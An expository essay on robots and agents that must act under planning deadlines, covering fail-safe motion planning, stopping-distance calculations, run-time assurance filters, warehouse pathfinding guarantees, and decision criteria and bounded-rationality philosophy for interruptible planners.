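A robot can have low regret, or run the best program for its machine, and still occasionally have no safe action ready. Engineers of robots and control systems therefore often first make sure that the robot can always fall back on a safe action, such as braking to a stop, and then let a planner improve on it if there is time. A late plan slows the robot but doesn't cause a collision.

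### A checked plan at every moment

The method works in cycles. During each cycle the robot follows a plan that a checker has already approved, while the planner works on the next one. The checker approves a plan only if it is free of collisions from beginning to end and finishes in a safe state, which for most ground robots means standing still out of the way. When the time comes to switch, there are two possibilities:

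- If the planner has finished a new plan and the checker has approved all of it, the robot switches to the new plan.
- Otherwise the robot continues with the old plan, which may bring it to a stop.

We can prove by induction that the robot always has an approved plan. At the start it stands still in a safe place, and "stay here" is an approved plan. If it has an approved plan in one cycle, it also has one in the next, because it either adopts a new approved plan or keeps the rest of the old one. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) uses this argument for self-driving cars. An earlier planner, described in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff), also keeps an emergency stop ready at all times.

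The induction holds no matter how long the planner takes or how many deadlines it misses in a row. The planner could be an exhaustive search or a neural network that sometimes fails to return a plan. Even the checker may run late, since an unfinished check counts as a rejection. Only the clock that triggers the switch and the controller that steers along the approved plan have to run on time, though the controller can miss deadlines in certain patterns.

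The robot keeps moving while the planner works, so a new plan has to start from where the robot will be when it switches to that plan. The checker must allow for errors in that prediction and for other people's movements. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each behavior of a self-driving car to supply both an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one. A verifier accepts the fail-safe trajectory only if it avoids every place that other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions.

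### How much clear road a late planner needs

A car at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ travels $v^2/2a$ while it brakes. If it drives on for a planning delay $\tau$ before braking, it needs a clear distance of

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car traveling at 10 m/s that decelerates at 5 m/s² needs 10 meters to brake. A planning delay of 0.5 seconds raises the stopping distance to 15 meters, and a delay of 2 seconds raises it to 30. If the sensors reach only 15 meters, the car with the slower planner can still be safe if it drives at no more than 5.8 m/s. At that speed, it covers 11.6 meters during the delay and 3.4 while braking.

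These distances are enough for the car to stop. To continue at full speed, it needs more clear road, because the next plan includes another planning delay before its own braking begins. When planning starts, the checker must confirm that $5 + 5 + 10 = 20$ meters of road are clear if the delay is 0.5 seconds, and 50 meters if it is 2 seconds.

Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design*, prove a general version for robots among stationary obstacles. If plans last for a time $T$, the top speed is $v_{max}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the robot's estimate of its own position, the sensors must reach at least

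$$(T + \tau)\,v_{max} + 2\varepsilon.$$

The plan must be long enough for the robot to drive for time $\tau$ and then brake within the area the checker has approved. In the car example, $T$ is 1.5 seconds, since a car that didn't brake would cover the necessary 15 meters in that time. With no position error, the formula again gives 20 meters.

When people are moving, the same reasoning gives a latest moment to brake. Suppose the hospital robot and a nurse are six meters apart and moving toward each other, each at 1 m/s. If the robot can brake at 1 m/s², it needs one second and half a meter to stop. If it starts braking after $t$ seconds, it covers $t + 0.5$ meters before stopping, and the nurse covers $t + 1$ meters in the same time. These distances must add up to at most six meters, so $t$ is at most 2.25 seconds. Its planner needs five seconds, so the robot has to brake before the new route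 is ready.

Pek and Althoff call this moment the time-to-react. Their car switches from its intended plan to the fallback only then, because designers usually want a safety system to intervene as late as possible.

### States that no plan can rescue

In 2003 Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama wrote about inevitable collision states, from which every possible path ends in a collision, no matter how fast the planner is. For a car heading toward a wall at 10 m/s with no room to swerve, these include every position less than 10 meters from the wall.

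A planner that checks for collisions only within its own horizon can steer the car into a state where it can no longer avoid one. Suppose the planner looks one second ahead and replans every half second. When the car is 10.5 meters from a wall and moving at 10 m/s, it would still be half a meter short of the wall after one second, so the planner finds no collision. Half a second later the car is 5.5 meters away, and even with full braking it hits the wall at 6.7 m/s. If every plan had to end at a standstill, the car would have begun to brake at least 10 meters from the wall.

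In simulations by Cserna and colleagues, robots that sped up until they could no longer brake had the same problem. Cserna and colleagues call a state from which the goal is unreachable a dead end, and suggest linking the lookahead time to the vehicle's dynamics as future work. Requiring each plan to end in a stop creates this link automatically, because a faster robot takes longer to stop and so needs a longer plan.

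Computing all inevitable collision states is expensive, since it involves every future path of the robot and of everyone around it. Most methods save work by assuming a single prediction of what others will do. Pek and Althoff instead compute a smaller set of states that are certainly safe, such as those in which the car keeps enough distance from the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle drives at speed $v_b$ and can brake at $a_b$, which is at least as hard as the car's own $a$, and the car takes a time $\delta$ to react, the necessary gap is

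$$\frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b} + v\delta.$$

If two vehicles drive at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and the rear one takes 0.3 seconds to react, it needs a gap of at least 3 meters to avoid a collision. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the rear one needs 6.75 meters. For a stationary obstacle, it needs 13 meters.

At high speeds, a car can start swerving into a free lane later than it can start braking, because the time a swerve takes doesn't depend on speed. Moving 3.5 meters sideways at 8 m/s² takes 1.24 seconds, including the reaction time. At 15 m/s, the car travels 18.5 meters in that time, while braking takes 27 meters.

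### Plans that only have to improve

Control engineers faced the problem of late optimization in model predictive control, where a controller uses a model to plan its next several actions, carries out the first, and then plans again. Many proofs that such a controller keeps a system stable assumed that the solver finds the best plan at every step, which it may not have time to do.

The controller first needs recursive feasibility, which means that if some sequence of actions satisfies all the constraints now, one will also exist at the next step. (Kousik and colleagues call a similar property persistent feasibility.) Designers can ensure recursive feasibility by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a region in which a simple local controller can keep the system forever without violating a constraint. At the next step, the controller can then produce a shifted plan with almost no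 computation by dropping the first action of the old plan and adding one action from the local controller at the end.

Having a feasible plan at every step doesn't guarantee that the system will reach its goal. Suppose a cart is 3 meters from its target and can move at most 1 meter per step. "Wait for one step, then drive for three" is a feasible plan, but if the controller adopts that same plan again at every step, it always waits and the cart never moves.

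Pierre Scokaert, David Mayne and James Rawlings excluded such behavior in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control (Feasibility Implies Stability)* (1999). Let $V_k$ be the total cost of the plan that the controller adopts at step $k$, and let $\ell_k$ be the cost of that plan's first step. The controller may adopt any feasible plan at the next step that satisfies

$$V_{k+1} \le V_k - \mu\,\ell_k,$$

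where $\mu$ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. If the cost of each step is the cart's squared distance from the target, the waiting plan costs $9 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 23$. After one step of waiting, the next plan must cost at most $23 - 9\mu$, so the controller can't adopt the waiting plan again. The rest of the old plan costs 14 and is acceptable.

No plan has to be optimal. A plan that moves the cart half a meter per step costs 22.75, while the best plan costs 14. The cart still arrives after six steps if the solver never improves on the slower plan, and after four if the solver finds a plan after the first step that continues at full speed. In general, the total cost drops by at least a fixed fraction of $\ell_k$ at every step and can't fall below zero, so the step costs must shrink toward zero, which brings the system to its target.

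The result depends on several conditions:

- The controller has a feasible plan at the start.
- Every step away from the target has a positive cost, which grows with the distance.
- The local controller keeps the system in the terminal set, and any cost assigned to the plan's final state falls fast enough there for the shifted plan to pass the test.
- Close to the target, plans use only small actions. This rules out a plan that makes a wide detour from a point right beside the target.
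- The model predicts the next state correctly. If disturbances push the system off course, the shifted plan may violate a constraint, so designers need to add a margin.

The first condition can be a serious obstacle, because nothing limits the time it takes to find the first plan. The cart can stand still while it waits, but Cserna and colleagues point out that a fixed-wing aircraft can't.

### Switches and filters

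Some controllers, including many neural networks, produce only a command for the next instant, so there is no plan to check. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), handles this with two controllers and a switch. A complex controller normally runs the system. A simple, verified controller can keep the system safe from any state in a known region. The switch transfers control to the simple controller before the system can leave that region.

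Suppose the simple controller brakes a car at 5 m/s², the switch runs every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². A car moving at 10 m/s could travel 1.01 meters and reach 10.2 m/s before the next check, and it would then need another 10.4 meters to stop. The switch must start the brakes whenever a wall is less than about 11.4 meters away. This works whatever the complex controller does, so nobody has to verify that controller.

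ASTM International's standard F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, applies the same approach to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with set limits, and when necessary a switch replaces the output of a complex function with the output of a recovery function. Manufacturers need strong evidence that the monitor, switch and recovery function work, but they can then use a complex function they could not certify by itself.

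A control barrier filter intervenes more gradually, by adjusting the controller's commands. It uses a function $h$ of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter accepts a command only if

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. If the controller's command violates this condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

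For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/2a$, the distance that would remain after full braking. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration $u$ to

$$u \le a\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 10 m/s and 20 meters from the wall, the car may keep its speed but not increase it. At 15 meters it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 meters it must brake at the full 5 m/s². Full braking satisfies the condition in every safe state, so the filter always has a command available.

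For more complicated systems, finding a function with this property can be hard, because it means finding a set of states from which a collision can always be avoided. The filter also has to solve a small optimization problem at each step, so its designers need a limit on how many iterations the solver can take. The condition assumes continuous adjustment, but if the filter runs every 0.1 seconds, a car can travel a meter between corrections, so the filter needs a margin. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies the method to vehicles on roads with boundaries of arbitrary shape.

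### Tests on a car and two robots

Pek and Althoff tested their method in 127 drives with a BMW 7 Series. For some drives, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and swung the car from side to side. In one drive, this planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s toward a foam dummy vehicle. The fallback took over after seven seconds, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy. In other drives, the car swerved around a foam pedestrian or onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that had cut in and braked. The car remained safe in all 127 drives. In the three scenarios that the paper describes in detail, verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

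These drives involved only simple traffic. To find out how often the system would intervene in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded people driving a 17-kilometer route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.6%, would have triggered the fallback. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these interventions justified. In 26 the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the system was too uncertain about its surroundings, and in three a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road.

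The other 54 were unnecessary. In 33 cases, the software did not account for right-of-way rules and predicted that other vehicles would turn across the car's path. In 14, the solver failed to find a fallback even though the situation was safe, and in seven, a vehicle had driven into a parking area that was not on the map. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Since the system didn't control the car on these drives, the recordings can't show how the traffic behind would have reacted.

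Kousik and colleagues do most of the computation before the robot starts. Their method, reachability-based trajectory design, first computes the area that the robot might cover, allowing for steering errors, while following any trajectory in some family, such as arcs of different speeds and curvatures. While the robot drives, each obstacle rules out the trajectories whose areas touch it, and a solver looks for the best of the rest. For a small car-like robot called the Rover, parts of the preparation used 473 gigabytes of memory, even after Kousik and colleagues had split the problem in two.

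They compared the method with a planner that grows a tree of randomly sampled paths and with a nonlinear predictive controller. Each planner was tested on 1,000 simulated courses for the Rover and 1,000 for a two-wheeled Segway robot, with half a second to compute each plan.

| Planner | Segway reached goal | Segway crashed | Rover reached goal | Rover crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability-based design | 96.3% | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
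| Random tree | 78.2% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Predictive controller | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The predictive controller failed because of the time limit. With ten seconds per plan, it reached the goal on 97.0% of the Segway courses and 99.6% of the Rover courses, but it was slow near obstacles. A faster implementation might have done better. The random tree planner also tried to brake when it found no new plan, but nobody had proved that the robot could brake without touching an obstacle.

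In another simulation, Kousik and colleagues reduced the sensor range to the minimum their theorem allows (1.9 meters for the Segway). The robots still never crashed, and the Segway reached its goal on 96.2% of the courses.

### What other people may do

The obstacles in those simulations stood still. In traffic, the checker needs assumptions about how others move. Pek and Althoff consider every legal movement of other road users and set pedestrians' top speed at 2 m/s. Suppose a pedestrian is 5 meters to the side of the path of a car traveling at 10 m/s. At 2 m/s, the pedestrian needs 2.5 seconds to reach the path, and the car can react and stop in 2.3 seconds. But someone running at 4 m/s gets there after 1.25 seconds, when the car is still moving at about 5 m/s.

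Pek and Althoff note that if a collision happens, the method can be used to prove that someone else broke the traffic rules. This may settle who is liable, but a hospital also wants its robots to avoid collisions that are other people's fault. Its requirement should therefore cover movements that people are likely to make, whether or not the rules allow them.

Wider assumptions about what others might do make the robot more cautious. Someone who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of 13 square meters after one second and 314 after five. If the checker required an entire trip to stay clear of such circles, it would approve very few trips. Pek and Althoff reduce this problem by planning the trip around what others will probably do. They use worst-case assumptions only to check the first part of the trip and the fallback that follows it.

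Extra distance from obstacles can also keep a planner from reaching its goal. With ten seconds per plan, widening the margin around obstacles on the Segway courses from 0.45 to 0.65 meters eliminated crashes for both rival planners. But the random tree planner then reached the goal on 71.9% of courses, down from 86.2%, and the predictive controller reached it on 83.5%, down from 97.0%.

### Where stopping is dangerous

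A stationary robot isn't always safe. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) simulated a robot that brakes at a deadline if its language model has not yet produced an answer. In 63,000 missions the robot never hit anyone while moving, but in 23% of them pedestrians walked into it after it had stopped. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, so the rate would probably be lower with real people. Still, the hospital robot that brakes after 2.25 seconds stops just as the nurse reaches it, and avoiding a collision then depends on her noticing it.

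Stopping is clearly wrong in other places, such as on a railroad crossing or in front of a fire door. The specification must therefore list where the robot may stop, and the checker must reject plans that end anywhere else. This makes the robot even more cautious, because it can't enter a crossing until it has a checked plan for leaving.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair. Its safe state could be a circle in clear airspace, but at 25 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees the circle is about 220 meters across. The aircraft also can't circle forever, so its fallback has to end in a landing.

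### Safe robots that never arrive

A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the induction. So did the predictive controller that had no crashes but reached no goals. Kousik and colleagues' robot also got stuck sometimes, when its route planner kept sending it toward a gap that its trajectory planner treated as too narrow. Several robots can also deadlock, each waiting safely for another to move.

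*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) presents a warehouse-robot path finder whose fallback also guarantees progress. The AI coding agents that developed it were told that the robots must provably reach every goal. Development took about 178 hours and cost roughly $4,800.

Before the robots start, the program selects a set of parking positions on the warehouse floor. Robots in these positions don't touch one another or block the paths between other positions. There is at least one more position than there are robots, so the robots can always rearrange themselves like the tiles of a sliding puzzle.

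In normal operation, heuristics propose movements, and a safety layer permits them only if they are collision-free and all the robots could still return to parking positions afterwards. The induction is the same as for a single car, except that a stored recovery plan for the whole fleet replaces the stop. The collision check compares the entire volumes that the robots sweep through, so it still holds if a robot moves more slowly than expected.

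To ensure progress, the program numbers each goal when assigning it. If the oldest goal is unfinished after a set time, the program pauses normal traffic and lets current movements end. It then sends all the robots to parking positions and moves the robot with the oldest goal toward its destination, shifting others out of the way one position at a time. New goals get higher numbers, so with $n$ robots at most $n-1$ goals can come before any given one. The robots therefore reach every goal in finite time, unless someone withdraws or replaces it.

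The finite time could be long. On one test layout with 17 parking positions and 16 robots, bringing one robot to its goal could take up to 256 shifts. At ten seconds per shift, that is about 43 minutes, and the robots might take more than 11 hours to reach the last of 16 goals.

The fallback is a last resort, however, and the heuristics normally work much faster. In simulations of a warehouse with 65 robots, the program completed 775 orders an hour, 58.9% more than the system that the warehouse company KNAPP had tuned for that site. An early version enforced the guarantee so strictly that the robots moved almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Throughput rose to about 350 orders an hour once the coding agent let robots move at the same time, provided that this preserved a way back.

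The proof assumes that every movement a robot starts will end, which is false if a robot breaks down in an aisle. It also assumes that the program controls everything that moves. In a hospital corridor, a group of visitors may block the way all afternoon, and no algorithm can guarantee that a robot will get past them safely. A progress requirement for the hospital robot therefore has to be conditional. For example, it could say that the robot must deliver the medicine within ten minutes whenever some route stays clear for that long.

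## One agent judged by each criterion

A robot that always has a safe action ready may still be slow, mediocre on average or far from what it could have achieved. To see how much the criteria's verdicts differ, we can apply them all to one agent simple enough to check by hand. It has Russell and Subramanian's three procedures: a quick one (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), a medium one (0.5, 5 seconds) and a slow one (0.7, 7 seconds). The deadline is again equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. When it arrives, the agent acts on the best answer it has finished, and earns 0 if it has none.

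This table shows what four programs earn under different deadlines. The last row shows an agent that knows the deadline in advance and runs the best procedure that finishes in time.

| Program | 0–2 s (20%) | 2–5 s (30%) | 5–7 s (20%) | 7–10 s (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quick, then medium | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Slow only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Quick only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
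| Knows the deadline | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Every figure in the next table is calculated from these rows. For example, "slow only" averages $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. A program's largest shortfall is the biggest gap between it and the agent that knows the deadline.

| Program | Average value | Chance of any answer | Chance of 0.5 or more | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium only | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 0.2 |
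| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 80% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 30% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Quick only | 0.16 | 80% | 0% | 0.5 |

The three procedures can form 15 sequences, but these produce only five distinct behaviors within 10 seconds. The one missing from the table, "quick, then slow", averages 0.21. So 0.25 is the highest average any sequence can reach, and the two programs that reach it are bounded-optimal.

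The two programs have the same average value but behave differently. If the threshold for a good enough answer is 0.5, "medium only" succeeds in 50% of cases and "quick, then medium" in 30%. "Medium only" also has the smaller worst-case regret. But if the agent must have some answer from 2 seconds onward, only "quick, then medium" passes.

The threshold level matters as much as the choice of criterion. At 0.2, the two programs that start with the quick procedure do best, with 80%. At 0.7, "slow only" does best because it is the only one of the four that ever reaches the threshold.

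An agent can also choose its program at random before it starts. Suppose it picks "medium only" 60% of the time, and "quick, then medium" and "slow only" 20% of the time each. Its expected shortfall is 0.16 whether the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, between 5 and 7, or later, which is lower than the 0.2 of "medium only". Its average value falls slightly, to 0.242. But in a single run it may now fall short by 0.5, so anyone who sets a requirement on worst-case regret has to specify whether the worst case covers the agent's random choice as well as the deadline.

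### Adding a default action

Suppose our agent has a default action that takes no time, like rejecting a letter in Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, and that this action is worth 0.1. All four programs now have an answer at every moment, so requiring some answer within 2 seconds no longer distinguishes them.

The default also breaks the tie between "medium only" and "quick, then medium". It yields 0.1 until a program has something better, which takes 5 seconds for the first and 2 seconds for the second. Their averages rise to 0.30 and 0.27. "Slow only" gains the most because it waits the longest, rising to 0.28, and "quick only" rises to 0.18. With a default in place, there is less reason to run the quick procedure first.

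If the default is worth more than 0.2, the quick procedure is useless and "slow only" becomes the best program. At 0.3, for instance, "slow only" averages 0.42 and "medium only" averages 0.40. So a better default can justify using a slower planner, even if that planner hasn't changed.

Because there is a default, an agent can also refuse every time. This agent averages 0.1, never reaches 0.5 and can fall short by 0.6. If the default is harmless, the agent still passes any test that counts only harmful actions, just as a mail sorter that rejects every letter never sends one to the wrong bin.

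Whether refusing is a mistake depends on how much the designer values a refusal. If a rejected letter is worth 0.6 times as much as a correctly sorted one, rejecting it is better than running the mail sorter's one-second network, which is right 59% of the time. If the two are worth the same, rejecting every letter is optimal.

Limiting the refusal rate can exclude the program with the highest average. When the default is worth 0.1, that program is "medium only", which uses the default half the time. A limit of 30% would rule it out and leave the two programs that start with the quick procedure.

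### Which criteria imply others

Russell and Subramanian say that one program dominates another if its answer is at least as good at every possible deadline, and they note that its average is then at least as high. Its chance of reaching any threshold is also at least as high, and its largest shortfall is no larger. Here "quick, then medium" dominates "quick only". No other pair among the four programs has this relation, so the criteria can rank the other pairs differently.

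Average value and average regret rank programs in the same order when regret is measured against the agent that knows the deadline. Without a default, that agent averages 0.37 whatever the other programs do, so a program's average regret is 0.37 minus its average value. The two best programs each have an average regret of 0.12.

If a program never falls short of the agent that knows the deadline by more than $r$, its average shortfall is also at most $r$. No program beats that agent, so the program's average value is within $r$ of the best program's. This guarantee can be weak: for "medium only", the guaranteed average is at least $0.37 - 0.2 = 0.17$, while the actual average is 0.25.

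The other implications one might hope for fail:

- The best average and the best chance of reaching a threshold don't imply each other. "Quick, then medium" has the best average but reaches 0.5 less often than "medium only", while "slow only" reaches 0.7 most often but averages 0.21.
- The smallest worst-case shortfall doesn't imply the best average. If the deadline nearly always fell between 2 and 5 seconds, "medium only" would earn almost nothing, yet its largest possible shortfall would still be the smallest of the four.
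- Always having an answer doesn't imply having a good one, as the agent that always refuses shows.

Going from an average to individual cases takes one more step, known as Markov's inequality. Let $S$ be the shortfall, which is never negative. The cases in which $S$ is at least $s$ contribute at least $s$ times their probability to the average, so

$$\Pr(S \ge s) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{s}.$$

With an average shortfall of 0.12, the chance of falling short by 0.2 or more is at most 60%. The true chance is exactly 60% for "medium only", so no tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the program than its average shortfall. For "quick, then medium" the true chance is 50%. The bound on the chance of falling short by 0.3 or more is 40%, while the true chances for the two programs are 0 and 20%, respectively.

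The same reasoning applies over many trips. If a robot's average shortfall is 0.01 over 10,000 trips, its shortfalls add up to 100, so at most 200 trips can fall short by 0.5 or more.

But the step is valid only if the agent can never beat the benchmark. Hedge limits regret against the best fixed option, which an agent can beat. For example, a robot could do 0.5 better than the best fixed corridor on 5,000 trips and 0.5 worse on the other 5,000. Its regret would be zero even though half its trips were bad.

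### Putting the criteria in layers

Since no single criterion covers everything, a designer may want to combine several. One natural order is to check safety first, then apply a threshold, then choose the option with the best average among those that remain. In the example, suppose that acting on an answer causes harm for 2% of the quick procedure's answers, 0.5% of the medium one's, and 0.1% of the slow one's. The default, worth 0.1, is harmless, and the quality values don't include harm.

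| Program | Chance of harm | Chance of 0.5 or more | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium only | 0.25% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Slow only | 0.03% | 30% | 0.28 |
| Quick, then medium | 1.15% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Quick only | 1.60% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Always refuse | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |

Suppose we first require a chance of harm of at most 0.5%, then require at least a 30% chance of reaching 0.5, and then choose the agent with the highest average. The safety limit rules out both programs that start with the quick procedure. The 30% minimum rules out the agent that always refuses. Of the two that remain, "medium only" has the higher average.

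For this to work, the safety layer has to be a limit on the chance of harm. If the designer instead ranked programs by their chance of harm and used the other layers only to break ties, the agent that always refuses would rank first, because its chance of harm is zero and that of "slow only" is 0.03%. Any robot that moves has some chance of hitting something, so such a ranking would usually favor a program that keeps it parked.

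Strict rankings also conflict with the Archimedean axiom, one of the axioms behind expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this axiom requires that if someone prefers P to Q and Q to R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to them as Q. Let P be a delivery, Q a refusal and R a collision. The axiom then implies that some chance of a collision is small enough to be worth taking to make the delivery. Someone who puts safety strictly first denies this. Their position is coherent, and dropping the axiom allows it, but few people who run a hospital could follow it in practice.

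A limit has a different weakness. It doesn't reward being safer than necessary. Under the layered requirement, "medium only" ranks above "slow only" because its average value is 0.02 higher. Over a million runs, that choice causes about 2,200 more harmful actions. If the designer considers each one worse than losing about 9 units of value, "slow only" is the better program. It therefore makes sense to count harm in the final layer as well as limit it in the first.

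The requirement must also cover the case where no program passes. With a safety limit of 0.01%, only the agent that always refuses would meet the limit, but it fails the threshold. The designer could then lower the threshold or buy a faster processor. Loosening the safety limit until something passes would defeat the purpose of putting it first.

The last layer, "the highest average among the programs that pass", is bounded optimality applied to a shorter list of candidates. This is easy to check when there are only five programs, but for a real planner it would be easier to check that its average is within a stated distance of the informed agent's.

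### When a reasonable choice turns out badly

Suppose the designer installs "medium only", without a default, and the deadline falls at 4 seconds. The agent has no answer by then, but "quick, then medium" would have had one. Was the designer wrong to choose "medium only"?

Philosophers give at least three answers, and *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a blog post on David Thorstad's theory of bounded rationality, compares them. The choice was wrong if judged by what actually happened, but fine if judged by what the designer expected, since the two programs had the same average. The post favors judging it by what the evidence supported. If the designer had records showing that deadlines always fall within 5 seconds but never looked at them, "medium only" would be the wrong choice by that standard, however sincerely the designer believed in it.

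The last standard seems right for designers, because a program would fail the first whenever it had bad luck, and anyone could meet the second by not looking for relevant information.

We must also decide whether to judge the program or the action it produced. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. She decides to take the first room that costs under $150, is within five miles and has three stars and breakfast. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely acceptable one near the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably want to change her booking.

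Herbert Simon's followers would call the booking rational because it came from a rational procedure. Others would call it rational because the room is good enough. Thorstad rejects both views and judges the procedure and the booking separately, each by whether it was the best available. By this standard, taking the first acceptable room was the right way to decide, but that room was the wrong one to book. The time and effort spent thinking count only when we judge the procedure.

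Thorstad's main argument against treating every result of a rational procedure as rational is that obvious mistakes would then count as rational. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. Their answer isn't rational, even though it may be rational not to double-check every quick answer, since checking takes effort and most quick answers are fine.

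The other argument is less convincing. Thorstad describes a mother who takes out a loan without thinking it through because she is busy finding money for food and electricity. She can't repay it and loses the family's home. She divided her attention sensibly, but Thorstad thinks her family can blame her, and infers that taking the loan must have been irrational. It's not clear that this follows, since a driver who brakes as fast as anyone could and still hits a child may owe the family a great deal without having driven irrationally.

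Still, separating the levels is useful for machines. If the deadline falls at 6 seconds, "quick, then medium" acts on an answer worth 0.2 when 0.5 was possible. An incident report can record separately that the action was poor and that no available program had a better average. Only a fault in the program would be a reason to replace it.

### What "can" covers

Demanding the impossible seems unfair, and philosophers often express this as "ought implies can". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth has no duty to lift it, because she can't, though she may have a duty to call for help. Thorstad applies the idea to thinking, and holds that nobody can be rationally required to use a decision method beyond their abilities.

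But "can" is ambiguous. The hotel guest could have booked the better room, and a chess player can physically make the winning move, but they may be unable to find these options in time. For any given deadline, our small agent has a program that does as well as an agent that knows the deadline: "quick only" between 2 and 5 seconds, "medium only" between 5 and 7, and "slow only" after that. No program does so for every deadline, so a demand to match the informed agent is impossible to meet overall, even though it looks achievable in each case. This is a good reason to apply "ought implies can" to programs and the whole range of cases they face, instead of to single actions.

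Not everyone accepts the principle that "ought implies can." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argue that some standards of belief apply even to people who can't meet them. A mother may be psychologically unable to believe that her son committed a crime, but if the evidence shows that he did, it still supports believing he is guilty. According to *Reconsidering the normative argument from bounded rationality*, commentators have generally found "ought implies can" unconvincing as a defense of human reasoning against charges of bias.

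Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish a yardstick from an instruction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic, but nobody would use them to teach children to add. Similarly, 0.37 is a good yardstick for our agent but would be a useless requirement.

It is also not safe to tell an agent to imitate the ideal as closely as it can. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, argues that thinkers who fall short of the ideal don't always get the best results by following ideal rules, whether they are choosing actions or forming beliefs. For example, our agent would always use the slow procedure's answer if it had an infinitely fast processor. If it does the same on its real processor, it averages 0.21 instead of 0.25.

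### Judging an unfinished answer

An agent that runs out of time acts on a view it would have revised with more time. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel calls such views transitional, as opposed to the terminal views a thinker reaches as conclusions. In one example, a murderer has framed Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred is guilty. After studying it carefully, she notices that it doesn't fit together, and her confidence falls to 2%.

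The evidence was the same throughout and never supported 90%. By the usual standards, her early view was therefore unjustified, but that seems too harsh, since it was a fair reading of what she had worked out so far. *Pro tem rationality* (Staffel 2021) proposes a separate standard for transitional views like this one. Such a view is rational if the thinker is using a permissible method, the view fits the evidence considered so far and how thoroughly she has considered it, and she holds it on that basis.

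A detective might glance at the evidence, see that it points to Fred, and conclude the opposite because she always bets against appearances. She would be 2% confident that Fred did it from the start, which happens to be right. She would rank above Fletcher if we judged only results, but below Fletcher by Staffel's standard, and anyone deciding which of them to hire would also rank her lower.

The same standard suits an interruptible planner. When "quick, then medium" has to act at 6 seconds, the quick procedure's answer is the right one to use, because it is the best answer the program has found so far. But Staffel leaves open which methods are permissible, so the standard presupposes that someone has already chosen an acceptable program and can't replace the criteria in the tables.

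Staffel adds that people usually avoid acting on transitional views, unless they have run out of time or the action will do little harm whatever they conclude. While she is still thinking, Fletcher might keep Fred away from the witnesses, but she shouldn't announce that he is the killer. A designer could build the same caution into an agent by letting it act on an unfinished plan only when the action is easy to reverse.

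Results still matter when we judge the program, because they are evidence about it. "Medium only" has no answer half the time even when it works as designed, so one failure is no reason to change it. Ten failures in a row would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, so the designer should then check whether the deadlines are really spread over 10 seconds.

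## Proving that an agent with an interruptible planner meets its requirement

Showing that an agent works as designed takes a proof, although a run of failures can show that it doesn't. Interruptible components make the proof harder. An ordinary component's answer depends only on its input, but an interruptible component's answer also depends on when the scheduler, the software that divides up processor time, stops it. The proof therefore has to cover every stopping time that the scheduler allows.

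Engineers give a component a contract, which guarantees that its error is at most $e(t)$ after it has run for time $t$. The rest of the proof uses only that guarantee, because tracing the component's code through every possible interruption is rarely practical. Unlike a performance profile, which describes the component's past performance, the contract must hold on every run.

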